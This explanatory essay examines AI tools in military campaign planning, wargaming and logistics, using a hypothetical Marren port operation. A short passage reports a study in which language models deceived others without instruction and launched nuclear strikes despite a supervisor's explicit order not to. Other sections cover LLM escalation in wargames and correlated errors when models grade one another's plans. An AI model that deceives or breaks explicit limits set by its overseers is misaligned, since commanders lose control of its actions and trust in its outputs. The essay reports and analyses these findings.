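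The aims of a campaign also conflict more often. Battle managers can usually agree on whether a weapon will destroy a target, but two good planners may disagree, without either making an error, about whether to accept a week's delay to save the cranes. Ohlund described the advantage of machine planning as exploring many options and keeping them open while the situation develops. That works well for an aircraft with several possible routes, but a campaign commander may have to commit ships weeks before they arrive.

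MA-Bench suggests that models would struggle more to foresee the decisions a situation will force than to describe the situation. They passed 72% of the items on limits, which the documents mostly state, but only 38% of those on future decision points and 31% of those on what the commander would need to know.

The Air Force seems to recognise the gap. After a further sprint in July 2026, Ohlund said the experiments were moving to ambiguous problems in which people must "weigh trade-offs" (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). Results from such problems would be more relevant to campaigns, especially if the judges also score intent.

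### The case for machine options

Participants in DASH-3 often forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense. That overstates the reliability of language models, which lose details from long documents, but a tool that stores every missile's range in a table will not confuse two of them as a tired planner might.

AI can also suggest options outside a planner's experience. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. Working with the DASH-2 tools made him consider a satellite, which would put no aircrew in danger. Campaign planners have similar habits, so an army officer at Marren may think of trucks long before fishing boats.

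A wider choice can help commanders discover what they want. When planning software has only partial information about its user's preferences, *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) proposes offering plans that differ from one another, so that one of them is more likely to suit the user. The Marren commander may not realise how much daylight travel matters until only one option provides it.

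Liikola and Blomvall (2025) go further in *Beyond Linear Planning*. The two officers, writing from a Finnish perspective, argue that step-by-step planning makes staffs oversimplify a battlefield that keeps changing. They want teams of AI agents to work alongside planners throughout an operation, offering alternatives the institution would not have produced and tracking the enemy's centre of gravity (the source of strength on which the rest depends) as it shifts. Their article is conceptual and includes no experiment.

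Under this proposal, objectives would no longer have to be fixed and could emerge as people and agents plan together. That could suit mission command, but someone has to keep the purpose steady. If Marren's planners and their agents adjust the objectives every day, the focus could shift from keeping people in their homes to keeping the port busy without any single decision that the commander would have noticed.

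Vidra and colleagues tested a small version of such a team. Five agents proposed plans from the standpoints of manoeuvre, intelligence, cyber, supply and protection. Opposing agents attacked the proposals, and the system revised the best two. It then chose the plan with the highest value of

*S = 0.45 × quality + 0.25 × fit with doctrine + 0.10 × variety − 0.20 × pressure from the enemy's best reply*

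The system chose a revised plan in 76% of 50 scenarios. Revision raised the measure of variety from 0.57 to 0.64 but barely reduced the pressure from the enemy's best reply. The agents were simple programs that drew actions at random, so a team of language models might do better, but the experiment still shows that plans can become more varied without becoming noticeably harder to beat. The formula also has no term for the commander's intent.

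### Different plans with the same assumption

When one model generates ten options, they all draw on the same training and the same summary of the order, with the same omissions. Running the model as several agents with different job titles doesn't change this if they all read the same summary. The options may use different troops and routes but still depend on the same mistaken assumption.

Extra options are then worth much less than they appear. Suppose each of three plans has a 70% chance of success. If their failures are independent, all three fail only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If all three depend on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they fail together at least 20% of the time. With 300 plans that rely on the same assumption, the figure is still at least 20%.

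Software can measure the variety in a set of plans only after someone defines variety. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) leaves the definition to the person who sets up the problem, and *Polyscene* (2026) uses a function that gives each set of plans a diversity score. A common choice is the average distance between plans, which can mislead. If two plans are almost identical (a distance of 0.1) and a third is far from both (0.9 each), the average is still high, at 0.63. The smallest distance, 0.1, reveals the near-duplicates. But neither measure can detect an assumption that the plans share if the software compares only units, routes and timings.

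A simpler check needs no software. The staff writes down what each plan takes for granted, supposes that each assumption is false in turn, and counts the plans that would still achieve the purpose. For three Marren options, the result might be:

| If this turns out to be false | Landing by sea | Advance overland | Assault by air | Plans left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge can bear tanks | Works | Fails | Works | 2 |
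| The neighbouring state allows overflight | Works | Works | Fails | 2 |
| Families will use the coast road at night | Fails | Fails | Fails | 0 |

The three plans look very different on a map, but they are the same for the families because all three give the road to military convoys during the day. A fourth option might otherwise copy the overland advance but move the convoys at night and leave the road to civilians during the day. Most distance measures would score it as a minor variation, yet it is the only one of the four that passes the test in the last row.

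The check finds only the assumptions that somebody writes down, and the model that drafted the plans is a poor choice to list them alone. Someone who didn't work on the options can help by starting from the purpose and listing what would have to be true for families to stay. A model from another developer might add other assumptions, although it has probably learned from much of the same text.

The staff should do this before it throws options away. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. If software shortens such a list for Marren by ranking plans by speed, it may discard the plan with night convoys before a planner sees it.

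## Wargaming the courses of action

The plans that survive go into a wargame, which tests each one against an enemy who reacts. In the usual method, as Park and colleagues describe it, the staff plays every friendly plan against the enemy's most likely plan and estimates the friendly plan's chance of success and losses. Software can play each plan thousands of times, while a human staff may have time to play it only once. This is one reason the buyers of Thunderforge wanted agents that wargame plans as well as write them.

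A wargame can protect the commander's intent by revealing a consequence that nobody noticed on paper, such as families leaving after a month of closed roads. But it also produces many of the numbers the staff will use to compare the plans, so if the game leaves the families out, the comparison probably will too.

### Players, umpires and dice

An automated wargame needs players for each side, an umpire who settles what happens when their moves collide, and a score. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe an open-source program called Snow Globe, in which language models can fill all the roles:

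1. The program writes the starting situation into a running record of the game.
2. Each player reads the record and a short description of its own character and aims, then states in plain words what it would do. It cannot see the other side's plan.
3. The umpire combines the plans into one account of what happens over the next month, or whatever period the designer has chosen. A standing instruction to include unexpected consequences makes it add events that no leader ordered, such as riots.
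4. The program adds this account to the record and starts the next move. At the end it can play the whole game again, and randomness in the models' wording makes each run different.

Hogan and Brennen tested this with two leaders who both wanted the same province. War broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both were told to avoid it under all circumstances, and in 14 of 20 when both were told to put their national aims first, even if that meant war. They warn against trusting the raw percentages, and 20 runs are too few for a precise estimate, since 14 wars in 20 would fit an underlying rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. More runs would narrow that range, but they wouldn't correct a wrong description of the enemy's aims.

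Snow Globe can't handle games in which exact map positions matter, so a campaign tool also needs a simulation with fixed rules for distances, fuel and weapons. Park and colleagues explain that operational-level simulations give each unit a single number for its combat power because there are too many vehicles to represent one by one. That number may be enough to predict who wins a fight for the coast road, but not whether families will drive on it afterwards.

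The umpire's freedom also affects the result. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, took 378 player actions from an exercise about an AI security incident. Players stated each action's chance of success, the umpire turned that into a target number, and the roll of a twenty-sided die determined the outcome. Epstein changed only the umpire, keeping the actions and die rolls the same. In one example, a player claims a 60% chance and rolls a 10. Under the rulebook, the target is 9 with a bonus of 2, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sets the target at 12 with no bonus, so the same roll fails.

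Running the same model again changed 3–6% of the outcomes when the rulebook supplied a starting target that the model could adjust, and 14–16% when the model set the target alone. Most of these changes cancelled out in the totals. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, yet the number of successes moved by only 8. A Marren game in which the mine clearing fails and the leaflet drop succeeds has the same success rate as one in which the clearing succeeds and the drop fails, but the port opens only in the second. Epstein measured consistency, not correctness, so a rulebook could still be wrong in the same way every time.

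### The score, the horizon and the enemy

Suppose the Marren staff compares two ways of taking the port and scores both by tonnes of supplies landed. An assault captures the port by the end of day 2 but wrecks the cranes, so ships can land only 300 tonnes a day. An encirclement takes until the end of day 8 but captures the cranes intact, and ships can then land 900 tonnes a day.

| Plan | Landed by day 10 | Landed by day 30 |
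|---|---|---|
| Assault | 8 × 300 = 2,400 | 28 × 300 = 8,400 |
| Encirclement | 2 × 900 = 1,800 | 22 × 900 = 19,800 |

The assault wins in a 10-day game, but the encirclement wins by more than two to one in a 30-day game with the same forces, scoring and commander's intent. The two plans are tied on day 11.

Thirty days is the better choice here because that is how long the province's fuel will last. The longer game would also show the consequences of wrecking the cranes, even if the staff's summary had dropped the theatre commander's order to keep the port usable. A wargame with a sensible time horizon can therefore recover part of the commander's intent that was lost in mission analysis.

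The enemy's reaction can reverse the result again. If the enemy uses the extra week to blow up the cranes, the encirclement also lands only 300 tonnes a day, or 6,600 by day 30, and the assault is better. Averaged over many runs, the encirclement is better unless the chance of demolition is above about 86%. The commander has reason to ask whether that probability came from an intelligence officer or from a default in the software.

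The same plan can look worse against an enemy that chooses from more replies. In Vidra and colleagues' benchmark, the friendly side won 92% of 50 simple scenarios when the enemy made a single reply, and 82% when the enemy generated eight replies and used the best one.

The enemy's best move depends on what the enemy wants. If the simulated enemy earns points only for stopping the supplies, it will shell the port. An enemy who wants to empty the province might leave the port alone and shell the road at the hour when families travel, and the staff would never see that move in the game.

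### Language models as national leaders

The best-known wargame experiments with language models had them make decisions for whole nations, a much higher role than staff planner. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive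 to how the scenario was framed. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

Elbaum and Panter tested how easily a user could reduce the escalation. They replayed the peaceful version of the Rivera game ten times for each condition with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Each action earned escalation points, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score per nation was 6.37. Reducing the model's randomness almost to zero lowered it to 3.33, and a short instruction to think through de-escalation before acting lowered it to 2.76.

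Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But the game did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so it can't show whether the calmer players were also less effective. The result also means that a sentence in a prompt can make the simulated enemy in a planning staff's wargame behave much more mildly.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. The models made catastrophic choices and deceived others without being instructed to, and better reasoning did not help. They also launched nuclear strikes when a supervisor had commanded them not to. This disobedience is the most worrying finding for a commander's intent, because the models broke an explicit limit.

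In Payne's own experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another and against themselves in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

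Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model made a concession, even a symbolic one, however badly it was losing.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every match against the other models, and its median peak escalation level was 175 on a scale that ends at 1,000. With a deadline, it won 75% of its matches and the median was 900, a level beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, the results suggest that a game's time horizon can change how the players behave.

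*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. The researchers, from the Washington think tank CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording. They put every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

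Models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may reflect real differences in strategy.

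Even the language of the prompt can affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same crisis game in different languages, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins outright, so the rules reward the choice the researchers were watching for.

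### From presidents to planning staffs

A head of state sets the limits of a war. A commander's orders already include most of those limits, and the commander usually uses a planning tool to work out how to move ships, troops and fuel within them. So a model that threatens nuclear war when playing a fictional president will not necessarily propose anything similar when planning for Marren.

The format of the tests also limits what they can show. Jensen and colleagues' questions included no way to consult allies or ask for more information, and the researchers did not collect human answers for comparison. They say that a fielded system needs its own tests, because its instructions, documents and tools may change how the model behaves.

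The inconsistency is more likely to carry over to planning tools, since they run on the same kinds of models. A staff that asks for a recommendation twice could get two different ones.

The studies are most relevant when a language model plays the enemy commander or the enemy's political leaders, which is close to the task the studies set. Payne's models never conceded anything. Against a simulated enemy like that, any plan that relies on persuading the garrison to leave would look hopeless, and plans that destroy it would look better. At Marren, an encirclement that left the garrison a way out might empty the port without a fight and save the cranes, but the commander would never see it succeed in the game.

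### WarMatrix

The U.S. Air Force first used its WarMatrix system in the GE 26 Benchmark Wargame, a two-week event in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on 27 March 2026. According to the Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part, including allied planners and leaders from Pacific Air Forces. They completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of fighting, and physics-based simulation informed the umpires' rulings. The Air Force says the system keeps "human judgment central to planning and adjudication".

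The U.S. Air Force's undated briefing *WarMatrix* describes how planners can search data on 22,000 platforms, enter in ordinary language what they want forces to do, and check whether it is physically feasible. A combat simulation called AFSIM then generates the outcomes. The briefing claims that the system cut the time needed to develop wargames and operation plans by 70–80%, but it doesn't explain how this was measured. It lists AI-generated courses of action as still to be developed.

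WarMatrix also logs decisions and the evidence behind them. This could help protect a commander's intent, because a planner who doubts a result can look for the assumption that produced it. But the March game was mainly about which forces and concepts the Air Force will need in future, so it is not evidence that WarMatrix can be used to test whether a campaign plan serves its purpose.

Six or seven days of simulated fighting may be enough to study an air battle, but in the Marren example the encirclement would still look like the worse plan at that point. Longer games may soon take little time to run. C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the Air Force was looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 30-day campaign would take a little over four minutes, and a staff could play it a hundred times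 in a working day. Not knowing how civilians and allies behave over a month would then be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

### When one model writes and grades the plan

The Air Force also wants more of the work to happen in one place. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*, the service asked companies for AI agents that can play against people or one another, and for AI that develops courses of action, writes the resulting orders and analyses the game for commanders. Park and colleagues propose that one model could write both the friendly and enemy plans, if it has learned the enemy's doctrine.

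Using one model to write the plans, play the enemy and umpire the game saves effort, but one mistake can then pass through every stage. For example, all three Marren options assume that families will use the coast road at night. With the same model in every role, the simulated enemy does not exploit that assumption and the umpire reports normal civilian traffic, so the plans do well in every run.

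A model from another company helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to a range of questions. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The correlation between their errors, *ρ*, averaged 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges,

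*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

which for three judges is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Correlated errors could greatly reduce the number of flaws a wargame catches. Suppose a model writing plans and a model grading them each miss 8% of flaws. The grader catches 92% of the flaws the writer missed if their errors are independent, but only about 40% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues tested judges of ordinary answers, not military plans, so the figure for planning could be better or worse.

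*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same pattern across more than 350 models, not just three. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models, the more their errors overlapped. Models acting as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

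Mixing strong models with weaker ones makes the judges more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three-model panel's majority verdicts were still correct more often than the mixed group's, 93.3% against 91.5%, so a staff shouldn't choose judges for variety alone.

People can also narrow what the grader has to decide. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decisions, three experts in military law broke principles such as proportionality into checklists, which a language model applied to each course of action. A wargame's grader could use a similar checklist of pass-or-fail items about the commander's intent. The model might still misjudge whether a plan satisfies an item, but the checklist would prevent it from leaving the families out of its assessment.

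### Playing it again with something changed

The easiest check is to wargame the same plans over 10, 30 and 90 days and see when, if ever, their ranking changes. If it never changes, the time horizon hardly matters. If it changes on day 11, the staff should tell the commander, because the choice of horizon then determines which plan ranks higher.

The staff can vary the enemy in the same way by changing its aims, its willingness to give ground and the number of replies it considers. Running the umpire twice on the same moves also helps. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain that variation matters more when an AI agent works in steps, because each output becomes the input to the next step. They argue that testers need to measure how much results vary between runs before relying on them. Epstein adds that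 analysts should count the rulings behind each conclusion. One published finding from the exercise rested on 15 rulings, and most of the AI umpires changed how often that finding appeared.

None of this removes an assumption that all the models share. To remove it, the staff needs people on the opposing side who did not write the plan and do not take their ideas from the same model. These people will have blind spots of their own and can play only a few games, but once they think of a move, such as shelling the road at dusk, software can test it in hundreds of runs.

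The staff should then report the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the enemy blows up the cranes. Half the runs of the encirclement land 19,800 tonnes by day 30 and half land 6,600, for an average of 13,200. If the province needs 8,000 tonnes to get through the month, the assault always delivers enough, while the encirclement falls short in half the runs.

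A commander who sees only the averages will probably choose the encirclement. Seeing the spread of outcomes as well might lead them to send a raiding party to secure the cranes first, or to ask the theatre commander whether keeping the cranes intact is worth an even chance that the province runs short.

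## Allocating supplies, transport and aircraft

The staff has to find ships, trucks, fuel and aircraft for whichever plan the Marren commander prefers. There are never enough to do everything, so how a headquarters allocates them partly determines what it can still attempt a week later.

By late August 1944 the Allied armies in France had outrun their supplies. Eisenhower gave priority to the northern advance into Belgium, and George Patton's Third Army stopped at the Meuse for lack of petrol. By the time fuel arrived in early September, the Germans had strengthened their line along the Moselle, and Patton did not take Metz until late November. Historians still argue about the choice, but Eisenhower made it knowing that it would slow Patton's advance.

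American planners face similar limits today. In *Statement of General Randall Reed* (2026), the head of U.S. Transportation Command told the Senate that over 85% of the country's combat power is in the continental United States, so the number of available cargo ships determines how much of the army can arrive in time. When ships run short, aircraft have to carry the cargo instead. Every regional commander also wants more tanker aircraft than the Air Force can supply. Ammunition used in one war is unavailable for the next. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* found that after 39 days of air and missile attacks on Iran, U.S. forces had enough of seven key munitions to finish that war but would face a risk in later ones for many years.

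### How an optimiser shares out trucks

Suppose the task force has taken Marren and has 100 trucks to supply its units for the next five days, or 500 truck-days. Most of the units are just south of the port, and a truck can take them a load and return the same day. The others are up the coast road to the north, a day's drive each way, so each load for them takes two truck-days. At their present rate of use, the southern units will need 450 loads over the five days and the northern units 100. Delivering all of it would take 650 truck-days, so some units will get less than they need.

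The commander intends to attack in the north on the morning of day five, to push the enemy's guns out of range of the coast road. The attack needs 150 loads delivered there by then. Everyone at headquarters has heard about the attack, but nobody has entered its needs in the supply system.

Here an optimiser has two numbers to choose: *s*, the loads going south, and *n*, the loads going north. If the staff asks it to meet as much of the logged demand as possible, the problem is

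*maximise s + n, where s + 2n ≤ 500, s ≤ 450 and n ≤ 100*

The first limit is the supply of trucks. The other two cap each delivery at what the units have asked for, and neither delivery can be negative. A truck-day moves one load in the south but only half a load in the north, so the program fills the south first. It sends 450 loads there and uses the remaining 50 truck-days to send 25 north. This meets 475 of the 550 logged loads, a fill rate of 86%, but leaves the attack 125 loads short, which rules it out.

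No plan within these limits can deliver more. Two destinations can easily be worked out by hand, but a theatre has hundreds, with many kinds of truck and cargo. Optimisers can handle such problems because, when every limit is a straight line, at least one of the best plans lies at a corner where limits meet. A common method moves from corner to corner as long as the score rises, and stops when no neighbouring corner is better, which proves that no other plan scores higher. (Aircraft and crews come in whole numbers, which makes the search slower.) But the proof applies only to the formula, which leaves out the attack. In the earlier notation, the fill rate is a *V* that omits much of what the commander values in *U*.

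The staff could try giving northern loads a higher weight, *w*, so that the score becomes *s + wn*. A truck-day then adds 1 point in the south and *w*/2 in the north. The plan doesn't change while *w* is below 2. Above 2, the program fills the north first, and northern loads jump from 25 to 100. Raising the weight further adds no more loads, because the system has no record of demand beyond 100.

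A hard limit removes every plan that breaks it before the program compares scores, whereas a weight changes a plan's score. The staff could require at least 150 northern loads (*n ≥ 150*). If they leave the old limit of 100 in place, the program will report that no plan exists. This result is useful because it shows the staff that the demand figures contradict the commander's plan. Once they raise the old limit to 150, the program assigns 150 loads to the north and has 200 truck-days left for the south.

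| Instruction to the software | North | South | Logged demand filled | Attack on day five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet as much logged demand as possible | 25 | 450 | 86% | Impossible |
| Weight northern loads above 2 | 100 | 300 | 73% | Impossible |
| Send at least 150 loads north | 150 | 200 | 55% | Possible |

The last fill rate counts only 300 loads, since 50 of the northern ones meet a need that nobody logged.

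Even if the staff had recorded a northern demand of 150, the program would still have sent only 25 loads there under equal weights, because southern loads take fewer resources to deliver. The staff has to record the need and also either give northern loads a weight above 2 or set a hard minimum for them.

Each load guaranteed to the north means two fewer for the south. Many optimisers report this ratio automatically (it is called a shadow price), and commanders should see it. At Marren, the units guarding the port would get 200 of the 450 loads they need, or 44%. If the enemy counterattacks from the south, those units could run out of ammunition and lose the port. The commander may be right to take that risk for the sake of the road, but has to know about it first. Alternatives include a smaller attack, a later one, or asking the theatre commander for the 250 extra truck-days that would supply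 both sectors in full.

Another drawback of a hard limit is that it stays in force until someone removes it. If the commander calls off the attack on day two and nobody updates the software, it will keep sending trucks north.

### Ammunition resupply and the missing need

The attack can be missing from the supply system even if everyone at Marren is careful. US Army units report what supplies they have, how fast they are using them and what they expect to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. If the software relies on those reports, the one from the morning of day two covers needs only up to the morning of day five, when the attack begins. The day three report is the first to include supplies for the attack.

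By then, each truck has time for only one more northern delivery before the attack, so at most 125 of the 150 loads can be there in time, including the 25 already delivered. If the staff had changed the schedule on the morning of day two, all 150 could have arrived. On day four, the commander might still believe that the attack is a matter of choice.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, examine how AI could improve this kind of planning, starting with artillery ammunition. Theirs is a design study, and they state that the systems they propose do not exist. They divide the work into four steps:

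| Step | What software would do | Data it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast what the guns will need | Work it out from the targets already in Maven | Planned targets, expected tempo, the enemy situation |
| Find out what units have and have fired | Replace manual reports with a live count | Accurate stocks; the present reports are known for gaps and errors |
| Draft the ammunition order | Keep a draft up to date for a commander to review and send | Stocks at every depot and loads already on the way |
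| Plan the deliveries | Match loads to trucks and routes within minutes | Available trucks, drivers and escorts; the state and safety of each road |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the software to be easier to get than the data, because delivery companies such as UPS already solve similar scheduling problems. They concede that UPS doesn't deliver off-road or under fire, but point to Army engineers' work on routes for those conditions.

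Another limit of the comparison with UPS is that a parcel company's customers have already said what they want and where, whereas a headquarters also has to supply operations that its commander is still considering and that some of the units involved may not know about yet.

The first step in their design could close that gap. If the Marren staff had entered the targets for the day-five attack in Maven, the software could have calculated the ammunition needed and added it to northern demand without waiting for a unit to ask. Using AI this way would make the supply plan reflect the commander's intent more reliably than the present reports do. It would work less well for fuel, food or medical supplies, because the need for them doesn't follow from a list of targets.

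XVIII Airborne Corps has tried part of this in its exercises. Payne and Tan (2026), two of the corps's logistics planners, explain in *From Reactive to Proactive* how they connected the system that controls artillery fire to Maven, so that the stocks shown on screen fell as the guns fired. The connection kept breaking in May 2025 but held for the whole five-day exercise in August, when TyrOS, a program from Rune Technologies, used the data to generate resupply options. Payne and Tan don't say how good the options were.

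Payne and Tan acknowledge that soldiers still type in the kind and number of rounds at the gun, so the corps can't yet do without the old reports. The forecast also assumes that every unit fires its full daily ration of ammunition, whatever it is doing, and that every planned resupply arrives. They call both assumptions flawed. Under the first, the forecast would treat a northern brigade about to attack the same as one sitting still.

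The second assumption matters just as much at Marren. If one northern load in ten fails to arrive, the staff has to send about 167 to get 150 through on average, and the south gets 166 loads instead of 200. To be more confident of getting 150 through, the staff would have to send still more. Payne and Tan want to base future forecasts on the munitions each planned target requires, much as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose.

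Another possibility is to train software on past supply requests so that it can predict what a unit will need. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning* describes research that would do this. The method should work for routine consumption, but the northern units have never made this attack before, so a forecast based on their record would be about 100 loads.

Other forces are experimenting too. *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre. The US Army's III Armored Corps has hired the start-up Gallatin AI to deploy and refine its planning software over 18 months, according to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software* (2026). The Strategist's *China's military AI logistics* (2026) describes Chinese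 work on forecasting demand, choosing routes and allocating supplies, in a military that has long regarded logistics as decisive in any campaign against Taiwan. None of this yet shows whether the software keeps a commander's plans feasible.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's other study is about aircraft. In a large air campaign, a headquarters issues a daily air tasking order that lists every mission's aircraft, target, timing, refuelling and radio frequencies. Each order takes 72 hours to prepare, so several are always in preparation at once.

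| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Main product | Proposed role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Air operations directive | Left for a later study |
| Choosing targets | 60 to 36 | Ranked target list | Keep one current list for everybody |
| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 | Master air attack plan | Gather the facts for people choosing weapons; draft the schedule of aircraft |
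| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order and instructions | Draft almost all of it for review |

The flying itself takes another 24 hours, and assessment continues throughout.

The case for AI is strongest when the commander changes their mind. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day. After that, adding a mission means taking aircraft from another, which changes the tankers, escorts and timings of other missions. Staffs can assign aircraft held on alert to a few urgent targets, but not to dozens. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two researchers saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit existing targets that had become more important.

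An optimiser could recalculate the whole schedule in minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that allocation, including human review, might then take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. They take the 12-to-18-hour figure from a 2005 Air Force dissertation and have no trial to support their own estimate. Even so, the potential speedup is a good reason to expect AI to help preserve a commander's intent, because an air force could follow a change of purpose within a day instead of flying a plan made days earlier.

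A single current list could also prevent some serious mistakes. Different headquarters often work from different versions. If one adds a hospital to the no-strike list while another is still using yesterday's file, aircraft may bomb the hospital.

Some of the data the software needs is very detailed. In one of the study's examples, a target requires four cruise missiles of a particular type. The software finds a squadron with two pilots and two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two missiles, but it has no record of whether the pilots are qualified to use the weapon. If it assumes they are, it may produce a mission nobody can fly, and if not, it may discard the only squadron able to do the job. Newer planning software already runs on live data in some Air Force operations centres, but the study found no tool that manages the whole cycle.

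In this design the optimiser receives the commander's purpose mostly as a ranked list of targets, and a ranking can lose part of that purpose. Suppose that trapping the enemy's guns at Marren requires destroying two bridges on the same day. A program that adds up points for each target may assign aircraft to one bridge and a fuel depot, because the second bridge is better defended and would need more aircraft. The plan scores highly, but the enemy can still move the guns out over the second bridge. The staff can prevent this by adding a hard constraint that the plan must include both bridges or neither, but only if they know why the bridges are on the list.

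The study lists several risks. People may think less critically, check less and give in to automation bias, and leaders may cut the time or staff available for difficult judgments. Data may be incomplete or corrupted, and AI can fail in ways its operators can't easily detect. The unlogged attack at Marren would count as incomplete data. The list does not include a score that treats every load as equally valuable. With such a score, the software could work toward the wrong aim even if all the data were correct and the people attentive.

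### What Transportation Command does with AI

The fullest reports of AI in real military logistics come from Transportation Command. Reed told senators in March 2026 that the command used AI models to manage bulk fuel, prepare transport budgets, predict demand and manage capacity. The command also wants to change from a "pull" system, in which units ask for supplies, to a "push" system that sends them before anyone asks. A push system could have delivered the 150 loads at Marren without a logged request if it had based its predictions on the commander's plan, but predictions based on past consumption would have missed the attack in the same way.

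The war with Iran gave the command a reason to move faster. In DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026), Reed credited "smart" systems with helping to show what was happening and to develop options faster. The command was then sending aircraft through other airfields and spreading its fuel among more sites, though the article doesn't establish how much of that depended on AI. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*, Reed said that AI also helps to predict where weather or rough seas will slow traffic. He added that it generates transport options for Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, early enough to influence that command's own plans.

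Vincent reports that when the war began, the command moved data scientists and engineers onto the floor of its operations centre, where they built about 33 apps in two weeks. One app searched incoming State Department cables for news that affected transport, such as limits on overflight or the use of bases. A tool like that could protect a plan's purpose by showing early that one of the plan's assumptions has failed.

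All of these accounts come from the command's own leaders, who have reason to favor their own tools, and none compares plans made with AI to plans made without it. They are good evidence that the command uses AI, but not of how AI affects any commander's intent.

Reed has also warned against the kind of efficiency that optimisers are good at. DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) quotes him calling just-in-time supply a "self-induced vulnerability", because an enemy can study regular, finely tuned deliveries and disrupt them. He wants AI to vary the routes instead. He also mentioned scarce data, flawed synthetic data and the danger that an enemy will manipulate the algorithms.

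By default, an optimiser treats an idle truck as waste. If the Marren commander keeps ten trucks in reserve on every day of the plan, the plan is safer but scores worse, because the limit on truck-days falls from 500 to 450. With the northern minimum in place, the south then gets 150 loads and the fill rate drops to 45%.

### What the commander should see

One of Transportation Command's apps gives Reed a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that the summary includes movements and how many were late, and that four or five people used to spend hours preparing it. This is a real improvement for a commander who wants to know whether the system is running.

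A similar summary would make the first Marren plan look excellent, even with every figure correct. That plan fills 86% of logged demand, and every truck could be on time. The plan that makes the attack possible fills 55%, the lowest of the three. A commander who sees only the fill rate will probably choose the plan that defeats the operation's purpose.

A better summary of the first plan would show:

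- each operation the commander intends, with what it needs, where and by when (the attack gets 25 of its 150 loads, so it can't happen)
- the last chance to change that (the morning of day two)
- which units go short, and by how much (the northern units get a quarter of what they logged)
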